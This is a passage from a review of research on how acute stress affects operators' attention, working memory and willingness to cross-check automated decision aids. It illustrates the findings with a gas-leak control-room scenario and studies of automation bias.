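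| Test | Cue that people might neglect | Far from the point of gaze? | Low priority? | Use of the cue under stress or noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure chamber | Light at the edge of vision | Yes | Yes | Fell |
| Bacon | Sounds | Does not apply | Yes | Fell |
| Hockey, outer lights rare | Outer lights | Yes | Yes | Fell |
| Hockey, outer lights important | Outer lights | Yes | No | Rose |
| Booth | The printed word | No | Yes | Fell |

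Priority predicts the result in every row, but distance from the point of gaze does not. The printed word shows this most clearly. The person is looking directly at it and finds it hard to ignore, but it is useless for the task, and it interferes less under stress. If stress favoured whatever stands out, the word should have interfered more.

Murata (2004) gives little support to the idea of a shrinking visual field either. Murata had people do addition problems of varying difficulty at the centre of their vision and measured how far out they could still take in information. Staal describes the results as mixed, although he also lists the study among those that support narrowing. Murata varied workload, not threat, so even a clear result would have been only indirect evidence about stress. Several other studies on Staal's list also used workload or time pressure, so fewer of them tested the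 effect of fear than the length of the list suggests.

Salience still matters when people have no clear task. Someone watching a robbery hasn't decided in advance to study the robber's face, so the gun can take priority because it is conspicuous. Priority seems to depend on both a person's goals and what catches her eye, and her goals count for more when they are definite.

Michael Eysenck reviewed experiments that combined a stressor with two tasks. In 1982 he judged that well over half the relevant published studies fitted the idea that high arousal makes people favour one part of a task at the expense of another. This is respectable support for a tendency towards narrowing, though a substantial minority of the studies did not fit.

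### Rival accounts of the same results

In 2011, Mara Mather and Matthew Sutherland proposed the theory of arousal-biased competition, which holds that arousal strengthens the competing cues that already have priority and weakens the others, whether priority comes from a person's goals or from salience. In one of their experiments, people heard an unpleasant or neutral sound and then briefly saw some letters, some darker than others. People recalled the darker letters better, and the unpleasant sounds increased this advantage.

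A simple formula, which is not theirs, shows the idea:

share of attention = priority^k ÷ sum of every cue's priority^k

Here k stands for arousal. Suppose the operator gives the aid's recommendation a priority of 3 and the gauges a priority of 2. When k is 1, the recommendation gets 60% of her attention and the gauges get 40%. If arousal raises k to 3, the shares become 27/35 and 8/35, or about 77% and 23%. If she had given the gauges a priority of 3 and the recommendation a priority of 2, the same rise in arousal would have increased the gauges' share from 60% to about 77%.

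Easterbrook's hypothesis also predicts that an operator would keep attending to a highly ranked gauge, so the two theories disagree less in practice than they might seem to. In Easterbrook's account, the top cue benefits only because there are fewer distractions, whereas in the newer theory arousal strengthens it directly. The newer theory also implies that arousal should matter much less when a cue has no competitors. This agrees with Broadbent's 1971 view that noise is more likely to have an effect when items compete for attention than when they appear alone.

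The weakness of the newer theory is that researchers can often decide what had priority after seeing the results. For example, they can say the gun had priority if people remember it, or the face if people remember that instead. Hockey avoided this problem by setting the priorities beforehand, through his instructions or by changing how often each light came on. A test in a control room would also have to establish priorities beforehand, perhaps by asking operators to rank their sources before the alarm.

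In their motivational-intensity account, Philip Gable and Eddie Harmon-Jones attribute narrowed attention to a strong urge to approach or avoid something, rather than to arousal or unpleasant emotion. They showed people pictures and then tested whether the viewers noticed large shapes or the small details that formed them. Pictures of desserts, which are pleasant but create desire, narrowed attention to the details. Disgusting pictures did too, but sad ones broadened attention, and sadness is unpleasant but seldom comes with an urge to act.

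All of these accounts therefore predict narrow attention in an operator who desperately wants to shut the valve. They differ about an operator who thinks the situation is hopeless. If she feels more sad than driven to act, the motivational-intensity account predicts relatively broad attention. That account has more difficulty explaining the effects of noise. Noise raises arousal without giving people anything in particular to approach, yet it made Hockey's participants concentrate on their main task. Gable and Harmon-Jones could reply that noise made people try harder at the tracking, which is possible but makes the account harder to distinguish from the others.

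### Narrowing is not tunneling

It is better to distinguish attentional narrowing from attentional tunneling, although writers on stress often say that people get "tunnel vision", and Staal calls Easterbrook's idea the tunnel hypothesis. Narrowing reduces the range of cues a person uses, whereas tunneling means keeping attention on one source or hypothesis for longer than is justified, given the consequences of neglecting others.

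Narrowing can help when the cues it removes are distractions. Tunneling is by definition a mistake, because it means neglecting sources that were worth checking. If an automated aid is wrong once in a hundred alarms, reading the gauges is well worth twenty seconds. An operator who instead spends that time rereading the aid's message, which she already knows, is tunneling.

A vivid display or an interesting puzzle can hold even a calm person's attention for too long. Someone can also tunnel on a hypothesis while using many cues. The operator might look at pressure trends, a map of section 12 and the maintenance log to work out where the leak is, without asking whether there is one. She would still not have made the one comparison that could prove the aid wrong.

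Narrowing and tunneling therefore require different measurements. To detect narrowing, a researcher has to compare how many sources people use with and without stress, and check whether they drop the lowest-ranked ones first. To detect tunneling, the researcher has to record how long people stay with one source or explanation and determine what they lost by doing so. A screen record showing that an operator never opened the gauges could fit either description.

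### Where the gauges rank

Stress should make the operator stop checking the gauges only if she gives them low priority, and Hockey's results with the outer lights show that priorities can change. If she had been trained to respond to a leak alarm by checking the flow readings first, stress could make her more likely to check them.

A gauge might also draw attention by looking threatening. Staal describes experiments by Öhman and colleagues (2001) in which people searched a grid of pictures for the odd one out. Participants found a snake or spider among flowers or mushrooms faster than the reverse, and those who feared the animals found them faster still. A reading that flashes red might draw attention in a similar way, although people have to learn to fear a red number and may respond to it less strongly than to a snake.

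Whether stress increases this pull is uncertain. *Acute Psychological Stress Disrupts Attentional Bias to Threat-Related Stimuli* used pictures that appeared for a tenth of a second and found that stress disrupted people's usual tendency to attend to threats. Mogg and colleagues had shown cues for half a second and found that stress increased this tendency. Ellenbogen and colleagues (2002) found that stressed people quickly moved their attention away from negative words, unless they were already in a low mood. An operator might therefore notice an alarming gauge at once but look away before reading it properly.

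She most needs the gauges when the aid's message is wrong, but in that case they would not look threatening. If the pressure sensor has failed and there is no leak, the two flow readings match, and nothing on those screens flashes or turns red. The threatening cue is the aid's message, so any tendency to favour threats would draw her towards it and away from the two ordinary numbers that contradict it.

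## What does threat do to working memory and deliberate control?

An operator who opens the gauges still has to compare them with the aid's message, which takes memory as well as attention. The gas operator has to go through five steps:

1. She keeps the aid's recommendation in mind.
2. She recalls what the gauges would show if there were a leak.
3. She reads the first gauge and remembers the number while she opens the second.
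4. She compares the two numbers and judges whether the difference fits a leak.
5. She remembers her conclusion until she acts on it.

Cross-checking an automated output depends on working memory, the limited store in which people hold and compare information for a few seconds. If acute stress shrinks this store or makes it less reliable, a person might begin a check and fail to finish it.

### Span tasks and n-back tasks

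Psychologists mostly measure working memory with span tasks and n-back tasks. In a span task, a person hears a list such as 7, 2, 9, 4 and repeats it, and the lists get longer until she fails. In harder versions, she also does another task between items, such as a sum. In an n-back task, she watches a stream of items and reports whether each one matches the item n places earlier. If the digits in a 2-back task are 4, 7, 4, she should report a match at the third digit. She then has to drop the first 4 and keep the 7 for the next comparison.

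The n-back task resembles the gauge check more closely, because it requires holding one number in mind while taking in another. But according to *The impact of threat of shock-induced anxiety on memory encoding and retrieval*, n-back scores are less reliable than span scores, and findings from them may not apply to other memory tasks.

### How much does stress impair working memory?

*The effects of acute stress on core executive functions* (Shields, Sazma and Yonelinas, 2016) pooled 51 studies with 2,486 participants, and 34 of the studies tested working memory. It measured the effect of stress as the average score of stressed people minus that of unstressed people, in standard deviations, so a negative number means that stressed people did worse. The last column of the table converts this to the percentile that an average stressed person would reach among unstressed people, assuming that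 scores follow a bell curve.

| Working-memory tests | Effect of stress | Percentile |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.20 | 42nd |
| Load not high | −0.05 (not significant) | 48th |
| High load | −0.30 | 38th |
| High load, best-controlled studies | −0.52 | 30th |

"High load" covered tests that measure the limit of a person's memory, and n-back tasks with n of three or more. The harm also grew with the severity of the stressor, which ranged from ice pressed to the forehead to an hour as a mock prisoner of war. A real gas leak probably belongs towards the upper end of that range, so the overall average may understate the harm to the operator. Shields and colleagues left out experiments where people did two tasks at once, because those need mental flexibility as well as memory. This was sensible for their purpose, but those experiments are the most like work in a control room.

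Shields and colleagues also found that stress made people worse at switching between rules (−0.30), although only six studies tested this. It made them better at holding back a habitual response (0.30) but worse at ignoring irrelevant information (−0.21). The last result is hard to reconcile with the Stroop experiments, in which stress reduced interference from the irrelevant word. Dang (2017), in a commentary also titled *The effects of acute stress on core executive functions*, argued that Shields and colleagues had misclassified several tasks. For example, they counted repeating a list in order as a test of inhibition, but Dang would count it as a test of working memory. Shields (2017), in *Response*, replied that the categories followed earlier research. Until researchers agree on what these tasks measure, the pooled figures on inhibition deserve less weight than those on working memory.

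A newer meta-analysis, *The Effects of Psychosocial Stress on Memory and Cognitive Ability* (2020), also covered 51 studies but found no overall effect of stress on working memory or long-term memory. It included only social stressors, while Shields and colleagues also included physical ones such as ice water. An average of zero could also hide some harm at high load. Even so, the two reviews together make it doubtful that stress reliably impairs working memory.

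Research on anxiety finds somewhat larger differences. Moran (2016) pooled 177 samples and found that more anxious people had poorer working memory. *Associations between anxiety and working memory components in clinically evaluated children* puts the difference at −0.34 for verbal tasks and −0.41 for visuospatial ones. These studies were correlational, however, and *The Relationship of Anxiety and Stress With Working Memory Performance* points out that poor cognition can itself make people anxious. Many participants may also have been anxious for years, unlike someone who is calm until an alarm sounds.

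*A meta-analysis of the relationship between anxiety and attentional control* pooled 58 studies with 8,292 participants and found a difference of −0.58 between people with high and low anxiety. The more anxious people were less efficient, but their results were not significantly worse. They had trouble with inhibition and switching, but not with updating the contents of memory, which is what an n-back task mainly requires. An anxious operator might therefore compare the gauges correctly but more slowly. The delay would do little harm if she had a minute, but she might not finish in twenty seconds.

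### Does a harder task make things worse?

Threat-of-shock experiments have found nearly the opposite pattern to the one in the table. *Induced-anxiety differentially disrupts working memory in generalized anxiety disorder* describes earlier work in which healthy people under threat of shock did worse on easier n-back tasks but performed normally on harder ones. Perhaps a demanding task leaves little room for worry. *The complex interaction between anxiety and cognition* predicts that this protection applies to verbal tasks but not to spatial ones. If so, how well people read a gauge under threat could depend on whether it shows a number or a pointer on a dial.

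Threat of shock also does not seem to impair simple digit span. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition*, a review of threat-of-shock studies, suggests that threat disrupts people's ability to maintain information despite interference, but does not reduce how much they can hold in working memory. Studies that used ice water or threatening pictures did find reduced capacity, so this explanation may apply only to some kinds of stress.

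Pilots do not fit either pattern well. In *Effect of acute stress on working memory in pilots*, Liang, Peng and colleagues (2024) put 21 young pilots through a version of the Trier Social Stress Test and gave 21 others a relaxed version. A psychologist and a flight instructor questioned the stressed pilots about their profession, and the possible questions included whether cross-checking is necessary. The stressed pilots then scored 95% on the 1-back task, while the others scored 92%. The groups did not differ significantly on the 0-back or 2-back tasks. However, the stressed pilots' anxiety had fallen almost to its resting level by the end of the memory test, so the study may show how pilots perform while recovering from stress.

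Comparing two gauges is a fairly light task, since the operator has to remember only one number and a simple rule. The figures from Shields and colleagues suggest that stress should hardly affect it unless other alarms and telephone calls add to the load, but the threat-of-shock studies suggest that light tasks are the ones most easily disrupted. Those studies are probably the better guide to the first minutes of an emergency, because participants do the task while the threat is still present, whereas in the Trier test they usually do it after the judges have finished.

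### Worry, noradrenaline and cortisol

One explanation for the harm is that worry takes up part of working memory. Eysenck (2007) describes this idea as part of attentional control theory, which holds that anxiety weakens deliberate control of attention and gives more influence to whatever catches it. Spalding and Nicholls (2021), in *Towards understanding the impacts of anxiety on attention*, note that worry mostly takes the form of inner speech. If the operator is repeating "412" to herself while she opens the second gauge, the thought "what if I cut off the whole town?" competes with the number.

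Moran found that anxiety had effects of similar size on verbal and spatial memory, and concluded that it probably affects a general control process that they share. If inner speech were the whole explanation, verbal memory should suffer much more. Under either explanation, worry could interfere as soon as the operator reads the alarm and continue for as long as the emergency lasts.

A second explanation concerns the catecholamines, chemical messengers that include noradrenaline and dopamine. The neuroscientist Amy Arnsten has argued that stress releases too much of them in the prefrontal cortex, the region at the front of the brain that supports working memory. *Development and validation of the socio-evaluative N-back task* describes the effect of noradrenaline as another inverted U, with fatigue at low levels, alertness at medium levels and stress at high ones. This could explain both the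 pilots' improvement and other people's decline, but an explanation that fits both results is as hard to refute as the Yerkes–Dodson law.

*Time-dependent effects of acute stress on working memory performance* (2023), a systematic review, proposes that noradrenaline impairs working memory in the first ten minutes after stress, and cortisol from about 25 minutes. If so, cortisol acts too late to explain a check that the operator skips in the first minute, though it could matter in an emergency that lasts an hour.

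The evidence for this timetable is mixed. *Physical Activity versus Psychological Stress* reports no change in 2-back performance either immediately after stress or 35 minutes later, although cortisol had risen. Shields and colleagues found that studies with larger rises in cortisol did not show more harm to memory. In their comparison, cortisol given as a drug impaired working memory at first and improved it after roughly an hour, whereas the harm from stress grew with time. They concluded that stress must act at least partly through something other than cortisol, and suggested the chemical signals of the immune system. Cortisol therefore seems more useful as a marker of stress than as an explanation of how stress affects memory.

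### From goals to habits

Stress might also change how people choose actions. Behaviour is goal-directed when a person acts to get a result, and habitual when a familiar situation triggers the action whether or not the person still wants the result. Habits demand less working memory, so relying on them under stress could be useful.

Lars Schwabe and Oliver Wolf found evidence for such a shift in 2009 and 2010. Their participants learned which symbols were likely to bring a sip of chocolate milk or orange juice, then ate chocolate pudding or oranges until they were full. Afterwards, unstressed people chose the symbol for that flavour less often, but stressed people kept choosing it. This happened whether the stress came before the learning or after the meal.

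*Does stress consistently favor habits over goal-directed behaviors?* (Smeets, Ashton and colleagues, 2023) repeated both experiments with larger samples and help from Schwabe, and found no difference between stressed and unstressed people. But the unstressed participants didn't avoid the flavour they had just eaten either, perhaps because the meal had put them off both drinks. Because the control group showed no goal-directed behaviour, the experiments could not properly test whether stress reduces it.

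Zwosta, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *No evidence for increased habitual or decreased goal-directed action control*, avoided this problem. They trained 129 people over 784 trials to press a particular key for each picture to win money or avoid losing it. Then they asked for key presses that sometimes conflicted with the training. Stress did not make the trained responses harder to override, although the sample was large enough to have a good chance of detecting even a small effect.

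There is still some evidence that stress shifts people towards habit. *Stress diminishes outcome but enhances response representations during instrumental learning* reports that, after long training, stressed people kept responding for a reward that had lost its value. Their brain activity also carried less information about outcomes and more about responses. Zwosta and colleagues cite other studies that found a shift only in people with low working-memory capacity. Stress may therefore push some people towards habit under some conditions, but it does not seem to do so generally. In the replications by Smeets and colleagues, participants waited twenty minutes after the stressor before continuing, so even a positive result would have been weak evidence about the first minutes of an emergency.

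Butler, Bowers and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Making Within and Outside Standard Operating Procedures*, looked for something similar in 43 British fire commanders. Each commander dealt with two simulated incidents. In one, children had fallen into a sinkhole, and official guidance allowed commanders to depart from standard procedure. The other was a contained fire in a flat, for which standard procedure was enough.

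| Where commanders departed from procedure | Number |
|---|---|
| Sinkhole only | 5 |
| Fire only | 18 |
| Both | 5 |
| Neither | 15 |

The sinkhole was more stressful, yet only 10 of the 43 commanders used their discretion there, compared with 23 at the fire. This is consistent with stress making people fall back on rules, but it could also reflect the very different risks of departing from procedure. At the sinkhole, a commander might have to lower a firefighter on equipment that could not bring them back up, whereas at the fire, departing from procedure could mean starting with one hose crew instead of two. Commanders who followed procedure at the sinkhole may have thought carefully and decided that the risk was too great.

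Even if threat does shift people toward habit, they would not always skip checks, because opening the gauges can itself be a habit. Habit would help less with working out what the two numbers mean.

### Stress and harder decisions

Memory scores matter here only if they affect decisions. Doroc, Yadav and Murawski tested this in *Acute stress impairs decision-making at varying levels of decision complexity* (2025) with 42 people, most of them students. Participants went through the Trier Social Stress Test in one laboratory session and a harmless version in another. After each, they solved 72 packing problems. For each problem, they saw eight items, each with a weight and a value, and had to decide whether any combination could reach a target value without exceeding a weight limit. They had up to 40 seconds and could not move or mark the items, so they had to keep running totals in their heads.

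The main analysis covered the 27 people whose cortisol had clearly risen under stress. They solved about 90% of the easy problems and 69% of the hard ones. Accuracy was 1.7 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in the cortisol measure, and this effect was about the same for easy and hard problems. In the full sample, higher cortisol predicted lower accuracy only on the hard problems.

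The researchers then noticed that participants had used all 40 seconds on about a third of the problems. The same rise in cortisol went with a fall of 4.5 points on those problems and a fall of 0.7 points on the others, which was too small to distinguish from no effect.

The paper's title and abstract present a general finding that stress impairs decisions, with time pressure as a possible moderator, while Doroc (2026) writes in the public summary, *Stressed and rushed?*, that "stress alone had little to no effect on decision quality" until time pressure accompanied it. The summary describes the pattern in the data better, but it makes the role of time pressure sound more certain than it is. Everyone had the same 40 seconds for every problem. Running out of time depended partly on how people were thinking, and it became slightly more common as cortisol rose. The experiment therefore can't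 show that a tighter deadline would make stress more harmful. According to both accounts, the researchers had not planned this comparison.

Doroc reports that when a solution existed, stress and time pressure together cut accuracy from 83% to 57%. Stress does not account for the whole fall, because people who ran out of time also did worse in the calm session. According to the paper, the fall was 18 points larger under stress, so about 7 points would have been lost anyway. The errors came mostly from answering "no" when a solution existed, as though people who had not yet found one concluded that there wasn't one.

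The experiment is also better evidence about cortisol than about stress in McGrath's sense. Cortisol was only weakly related to how much stress people reported feeling during the task. The eye-tracking data gave little support to attentional narrowing, because stressed people who ran out of time looked at slightly more of the items, though more briefly.

Threat seems to leave some decisions unchanged. Robinson, Bond and Roiser (2015), in *The impact of threat of shock on the framing effect*, gave 83 people a choice between a sure sum and a gamble. People gambled on 54% of trials when the wording described the sure option as a loss, and on 37% when it described the same option as a gain. Threat of shock raised their anxiety from 2 to 6 out of 10 but did not change this bias. It also did not change how strongly 36 people preferred money now to money later. A statistical model without an effect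 of stress on this preference fitted the data more than 150 times better than one that included it.

These results are compatible with those of Doroc and colleagues, because the options stayed on the screen, so participants had little to remember, and they could choose by preference without working anything out. The results count against the idea that threat disrupts all careful decisions. *The impact of anxiety upon cognition* likewise concludes that threat of shock harms working memory but leaves some abilities, such as planning, intact.

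### Where a comparison could fail

The gas operator is least likely to forget the recommendation, because it stays on the main screen. But she has to retrieve from long-term memory the rule about what the gauges should show. *Memory under pressure*, a study of 111 people, found signs that stress impairs free recall. A veteran who has used the rule for years would probably still remember it, but a novice might read both gauges correctly and not know what the readings mean.

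The first gauge reading looks more vulnerable. She has seen the number only once, it disappears when she opens the other screen, and the second number can interfere with her memory of it. If she realises she has forgotten it, she can go back and check, which takes a few seconds. If she remembers 421 instead of 412, she may see a leak that isn't there and believe she has confirmed the aid's diagnosis.

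Small losses can also add up, because the operator has to get every step right. Suppose a calm operator succeeds at each of the five steps 98% of the time. If the steps are independent, she completes the comparison correctly about 90% of the time (0.98⁵). If stress lowers her success rate at each step to 95%, she completes it correctly only about 77% of the time. These numbers are invented, and stress probably doesn't affect every step equally, but they show how a modest effect on memory could lead to errors in many checks.

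Her conclusion may be the easiest thing for her to forget. Suppose she works out that the flows match, but a second alarm sounds before she cancels the closure. When she turns back to the main screen, it still displays "Leak in section 12, close the inlet valve", while her finding is only in her memory. If she has forgotten it, the only answer she can see is the aid's message.

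## How could stress lead an operator to accept the display?

Suppose the gas operator closes the valve on the aid's advice without opening the flow gauges. Attentional narrowing explains her mistake only if four things are true:

1. The aid's message stands out, and it already tells her what to do.
2. The gauges rank below the message in her priorities, and opening them takes effort.
3. Stress makes her stop using the sources she ranks lowest.
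4. She acts on the message without comparing it with anything else.

Only the third step involves stress. The other three could happen without it, so a stressed operator who skips the gauges might have skipped them anyway.

### A ready-made answer

A displayed answer can replace a person's own judgement even when the person isn't frightened. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, trained 56 engineering students to look after a spacecraft's simulated air supply. When something failed, an alarm came on and the students had to find the cause from tank levels, flow rates and graphs. Each reading was hidden until they clicked on it, then appeared for ten seconds. Three groups of 14 also had an aid that displayed a diagnosis. The researchers told them the aid was highly reliable but not perfect, and that they should check each diagnosis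 before acting on it.

The aid diagnosed 18 faults in a row correctly and then got the next one wrong. Of the 42 students who had the aid, 18 accepted the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 students without the aid, 13 identified the fault correctly, so it wasn't especially hard to find.

Operators might be more tempted to accept a message that recommends an action than one that only says what is wrong. Manzey and colleagues describe an experiment by Sarter and Schroeder (2001) in which pilots had to deal with ice on the aircraft. One aid said whether the ice was on the wings or the tailplane, and another also recommended what to do. Pilots followed wrong advice even though the feel of the aircraft contradicted it, and wrong advice did more harm when it included a recommendation. The engineering students didn't show this pattern. Six of 14 accepted the wrong diagnosis from an aid that only diagnosed,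 seven from one that also listed the actions to take, and five from one that carried out the repair once they confirmed it. A real difference could easily go undetected in groups this small, but the diagnosis alone was evidently enough to mislead many of the students.

People also seek out ready-made answers. Staal describes a naval simulation by Entin and Serfaty (1990) in which participants had to decide whether a submarine was friendly. They could spend time getting a raw sensor reading or the opinion of a consultant who had already interpreted the data. When the decision was hard, they typically preferred the consultant, especially as time pressure and workload rose. The aid's message is like the consultant's opinion, and the gas operator's gauges are like the sensor. But preferring a ready-made answer doesn't necessarily stop people from looking further. Participants also gathered more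 information for hard decisions than for easy ones, and in an earlier version of the simulation people gathered more than was worth the time.

### What it costs to open a gauge

The students in the spacecraft experiment checked less when checking was more laborious, though not by much. While the aid was still giving correct diagnoses, they completed this share of the necessary steps:

| What a full check required | Share completed |
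|---|---|
| Two readings | 97.6% |
| Three or four readings | 93.1% |
| Two readings and two adjustments to the system | 91.1% |

In the hardest cases, the group whose automated aid also did the repairs checked the least. Most of its members opened the readings but tended to skip the adjustments.

Over time, the students also stopped opening readings that were useful but not necessary, while continuing to open nearly all the necessary ones. Easterbrook predicted that arousal would make people lose the less relevant cues first, but these students were under no particular threat. They had probably learned which readings they could do without. An experienced operator who opens few screens in an emergency may have dropped the others years ago for the same reason.

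The cost of information also affects how much of it people consult when they have no automated aid. Bröder (2000), whose work Staal reviews, had people play an artificial stock market and found that they consulted more information when it was cheap and tended to rely on the single best cue when it was expensive.

In another experiment with the spacecraft task, Lorenz and colleagues (2002) used an aid that waited for a fixed period and then carried out its plan unless the participant vetoed it. Participants spent more time cross-checking with this aid than with one that left the actions to them, perhaps because checking during the wait didn't delay the repair. However, Manzey and colleagues caution that practice and differences in time pressure make the result hard to interpret.

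But making a check easier does not always prevent errors. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), 193 people chose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. An aid recommended one vehicle, and its information was accurate on either 65% or 90% of missions. The screen showed a map of hazards and the aid's final scores for each vehicle. For half the participants, it also showed which hazards the aid had counted and how much the aid had added or subtracted for each, so they could compare these figures with the map.

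The extra detail made decisions faster and more accurate overall, but it didn't reduce people's greater tendency to accept wrong advice from the more reliable aid. Gegoff and colleagues suggest that people check a reliable aid less. If so, a clearer display would do little to help someone who seldom looks at it.

### When is a check worth making?

Gegoff and colleagues describe models in which people look at a source according to how valuable they expect it to be and how much effort it takes to reach. A simple rule of this kind can separate several ways in which stress might lead to a skipped check. A check is worth making when:

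p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the automated output is wrong, d is the chance that the check reveals the error, L is the loss that catching the error would avoid, and C is the effort that checking takes. L and C must be in the same units, such as minutes of work. The table applies the rule to invented numbers.

| Operator's situation | p | d | L | C | p × d × L | Is the check worth making? |
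|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calm, with enough time | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 4 | Yes |
| Time pressure | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 5 | 4 | No |
| Weaker working memory | 0.05 | 0.3 | 100 | 2 | 1.5 | No |
| Attentional narrowing | 0.05 | 0.8 | 100 | 2 | 4 | Yes, but she never considers it |

Under time pressure, the operator needs the twenty seconds the check takes for something else, so skipping it is a reasonable decision. Weaker working memory makes the check less useful because she is more likely to muddle the readings. Attentional narrowing doesn't change how useful the check is or how much she needs the time for other tasks. The check would still be worth doing, but she doesn't think to open the gauges.

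The rule also shows how unreliable the aid has to be before a check is worthwhile. Dividing both sides by d × L gives:

p > C ÷ (d × L)

The calm operator should check the aid when it is wrong more than 2.5% of the time. Under time pressure, the threshold rises to 6.25%, and with weaker working memory to about 6.7%. These thresholds fall as the stakes rise. If L were 1,000 instead of 100, the check would be worth making in every row of the table. Cutting off a town's heating in January is a very large loss, so a deadline would justify skipping a twenty-second check only if the delay were also very harmful, as it might be if gas were escaping.

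A poor check can also lead the operator to reject a correct message. Suppose this happens in 5% of the cases where the aid is right, and does 20 units of harm each time. The expected harm is 0.95 × 0.05 × 20, or 0.95, which reduces the value of the calm operator's check from 4 to about 3. If weaker working memory raised the stressed operator's rate to 15%, the expected harm would be 2.85. That exceeds her expected gain of 1.5, so she would do better not to check the gauges, even if reading them took no time or effort.

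Some researchers think that much of what others call complacency is a sensible response to this trade-off. Gadala's (2017) doctoral thesis, *Automation Bias*, summarises an argument by Wickens and colleagues that people often know the automation is imperfect but depend on it anyway to save effort for other tasks. But this argument doesn't explain why someone would skip an easy check that would have prevented a disaster, unless they badly misjudged one of the terms in the rule.

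An operator acts on her beliefs about p and d, and those beliefs may be wrong. If her working memory gets worse without her noticing, she will probably still open the gauges, but the comparison will fail. Her poorer memory would lead her to skip the check only if she sensed that she was too flustered to benefit from it. The evidence that people with less memory available consult fewer sources is mixed. Staal reports that Bröder (2003) expected a demanding memory task to push people towards simpler decision strategies, but did not find that it did. Dougherty and Hunter (2003), however, concluded that people with larger working-memory spans compare more alternatives.

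Stress might also make the operator doubt herself. Gadala cites several studies in which people were more likely to accept a machine's advice when they were less confident in their own decision. An operator who has lost confidence in her own judgment might therefore show strong automation bias even if her attention hasn't narrowed, and close the valve despite two matching gauges.

### Scanning under threat

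The third step in the chain needs evidence that threat makes people consult fewer sources. Keinan (1987) came fairly close to testing this. In his experiment, 101 students worked through multiple-choice analogy problems on a computer with no time limit, some under threat of electric shock. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, and they went through the options in a less orderly way. It made no difference whether they could control the threat. How students scanned the options was also related to whether they answered correctly.

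The threatened students had no deadline, so they can't simply have run out of time. But a person who expects a shock has a good reason to finish the task quickly. Each extra look kept them under threat longer, so C in the rule may have risen even without a deadline. Either narrowing or a wish to finish could therefore explain the early answers. The wish to finish is a weaker explanation for their disordered search, since going through the options in order takes no longer than jumping between them.

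The students' options also differed from the gas operator's sources in that no aid had marked one option as the answer, and none was an independent check on another. Keinan showed that threatened people may stop looking too soon, but not that they keep the recommendation and drop the evidence against it.

Staal presents the experiment as support for a theory that Irving Janis and Leon Mann published in 1977. They argued that severe stress over a decision can produce hypervigilance, a state in which a person searches frantically, shifts attention rapidly, and considers fewer and poorer alternatives. Hypervigilance is closer to Wachtel's idea of a beam of attention that jumps about than to Easterbrook's shrinking range of cues.

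Both kinds of behaviour could leave the operator with nothing but the aid's message. Baradell and Klein (1993) found that people who were very aware of their bodily sensations and had recently been through unpleasant events considered fewer options, scanned them less systematically, and returned more often to ones they had already seen. This suggests how an operator could keep looking at screens without reaching the one that mattered. The study is only indirect evidence about emergencies, because the participants' stress came from life events rather than an immediate threat.

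Hypervigilance is not always harmful. Driskell, Copper and Moran (1994) found that people who used a hypervigilant strategy did better than those who used a careful, systematic one, and that time pressure worsened performance only for those using the careful strategy. This makes sense if the careful strategy needs more time than is available. An operator with twenty seconds may learn more from a quick glance at both gauges than from a methodical review if time runs out before she reaches them.

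### Skipped checks without stress

In 2010, Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey proposed a model that can explain skipped checks without acute stress as a cause. In their model, features of the person, the situation and the automation combine to produce what they call complacency potential, a tendency to attend less carefully to a particular system. An operator who also has other work to do shifts attention from the automated task to her manual tasks. She may then consult fewer sources, or consult them without properly taking in what they show.

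The model also includes feedback. Each time the aid is right, the operator trusts it more and sees less need to check. Skipping a check usually has no bad result, so she becomes more likely to skip the next one. When she catches the aid in an error, she trusts it less and checks more.

Manzey and colleagues tested this in a second experiment with 88 students. Half saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session. When the aid gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, 2 of these 44 students accepted it, compared with 9 of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Among students in the longer sessions, those who had seen an early failure opened 97.4% of the necessary readings, compared with 92.0% for those who had not. The students who had seen an early failure slowly regained trust as the aid kept being right, but they went on checking.

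The evidence for the other half of the feedback loop, in which success leads to complacency, was weaker. Among students with no experience of failure, 6 of 22 accepted the wrong diagnosis after five correct ones, and 3 of 22 did so after twenty. If complacency developed this quickly, the second group should have accepted the wrong diagnosis more often. An afternoon in a laboratory may be too short to produce a habit that operators develop over years.

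Acute stress could be one of the personal or situational features in the model, but the model does not require it. The best illustration is an experiment that Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh published in 1993. Participants tracked a target and managed fuel by hand while an automated system monitored the engine for faults and sometimes missed one. Participants detected 33% of the system's failures when its reliability stayed constant and 82% when its reliability kept changing. In a separate experiment where monitoring the engine was their only task, they detected failures very well under both conditions.

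The participants in the constant condition missed two thirds of the failures, although they were not under threat. If operators in a simulated emergency missed the same proportion, that result alone would not show that stress had any effect. A researcher would need to compare them with a calm group that had the same aid, the same other tasks and the same experience of the aid being right.

The engine display in the 1993 study was off to one side, so participants may have missed failures partly because they were looking elsewhere. Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman tested this in 1997 by moving the display to the centre of the screen. Their twelve participants still monitored it poorly when its reliability was constant and well when its reliability varied.

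A shrinking field of view can't easily explain this, because the neglected display was directly in front of them. The idea that people drop low-priority cues fits better, since a display can be in the center of the screen and still be someone's lowest priority. Moving the flow readings to the gas operator's main screen therefore might not be enough to make her use them.

Parasuraman and Manzey's emphasis on competing tasks also has critics. Gadala reports that a 2016 review by Lyell and colleagues found automation bias in people who had only one task, especially in healthcare. A single task can still be demanding, since a doctor who is only prescribing drugs may have many interactions and doses to look up. These cases suggest that people can fail to check because checking is laborious, even when no other task competes for their attention.

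### Opening every reading and still getting it wrong

In the last step of the chain, the operator acts without comparing the display with independent sources. In the first spacecraft experiment, 11 of the 18 people who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that the aid was wrong, so unopened readings could account for only the other 7 cases.

While the aid was right, the students who later caught its error spent about as long on each reading as everyone else. When the readings contradicted the aid, they slowed down, while the students who accepted the wrong diagnosis kept to their usual pace. Manzey and colleagues suspected that many of the students who accepted it had looked at the numbers without taking them in.

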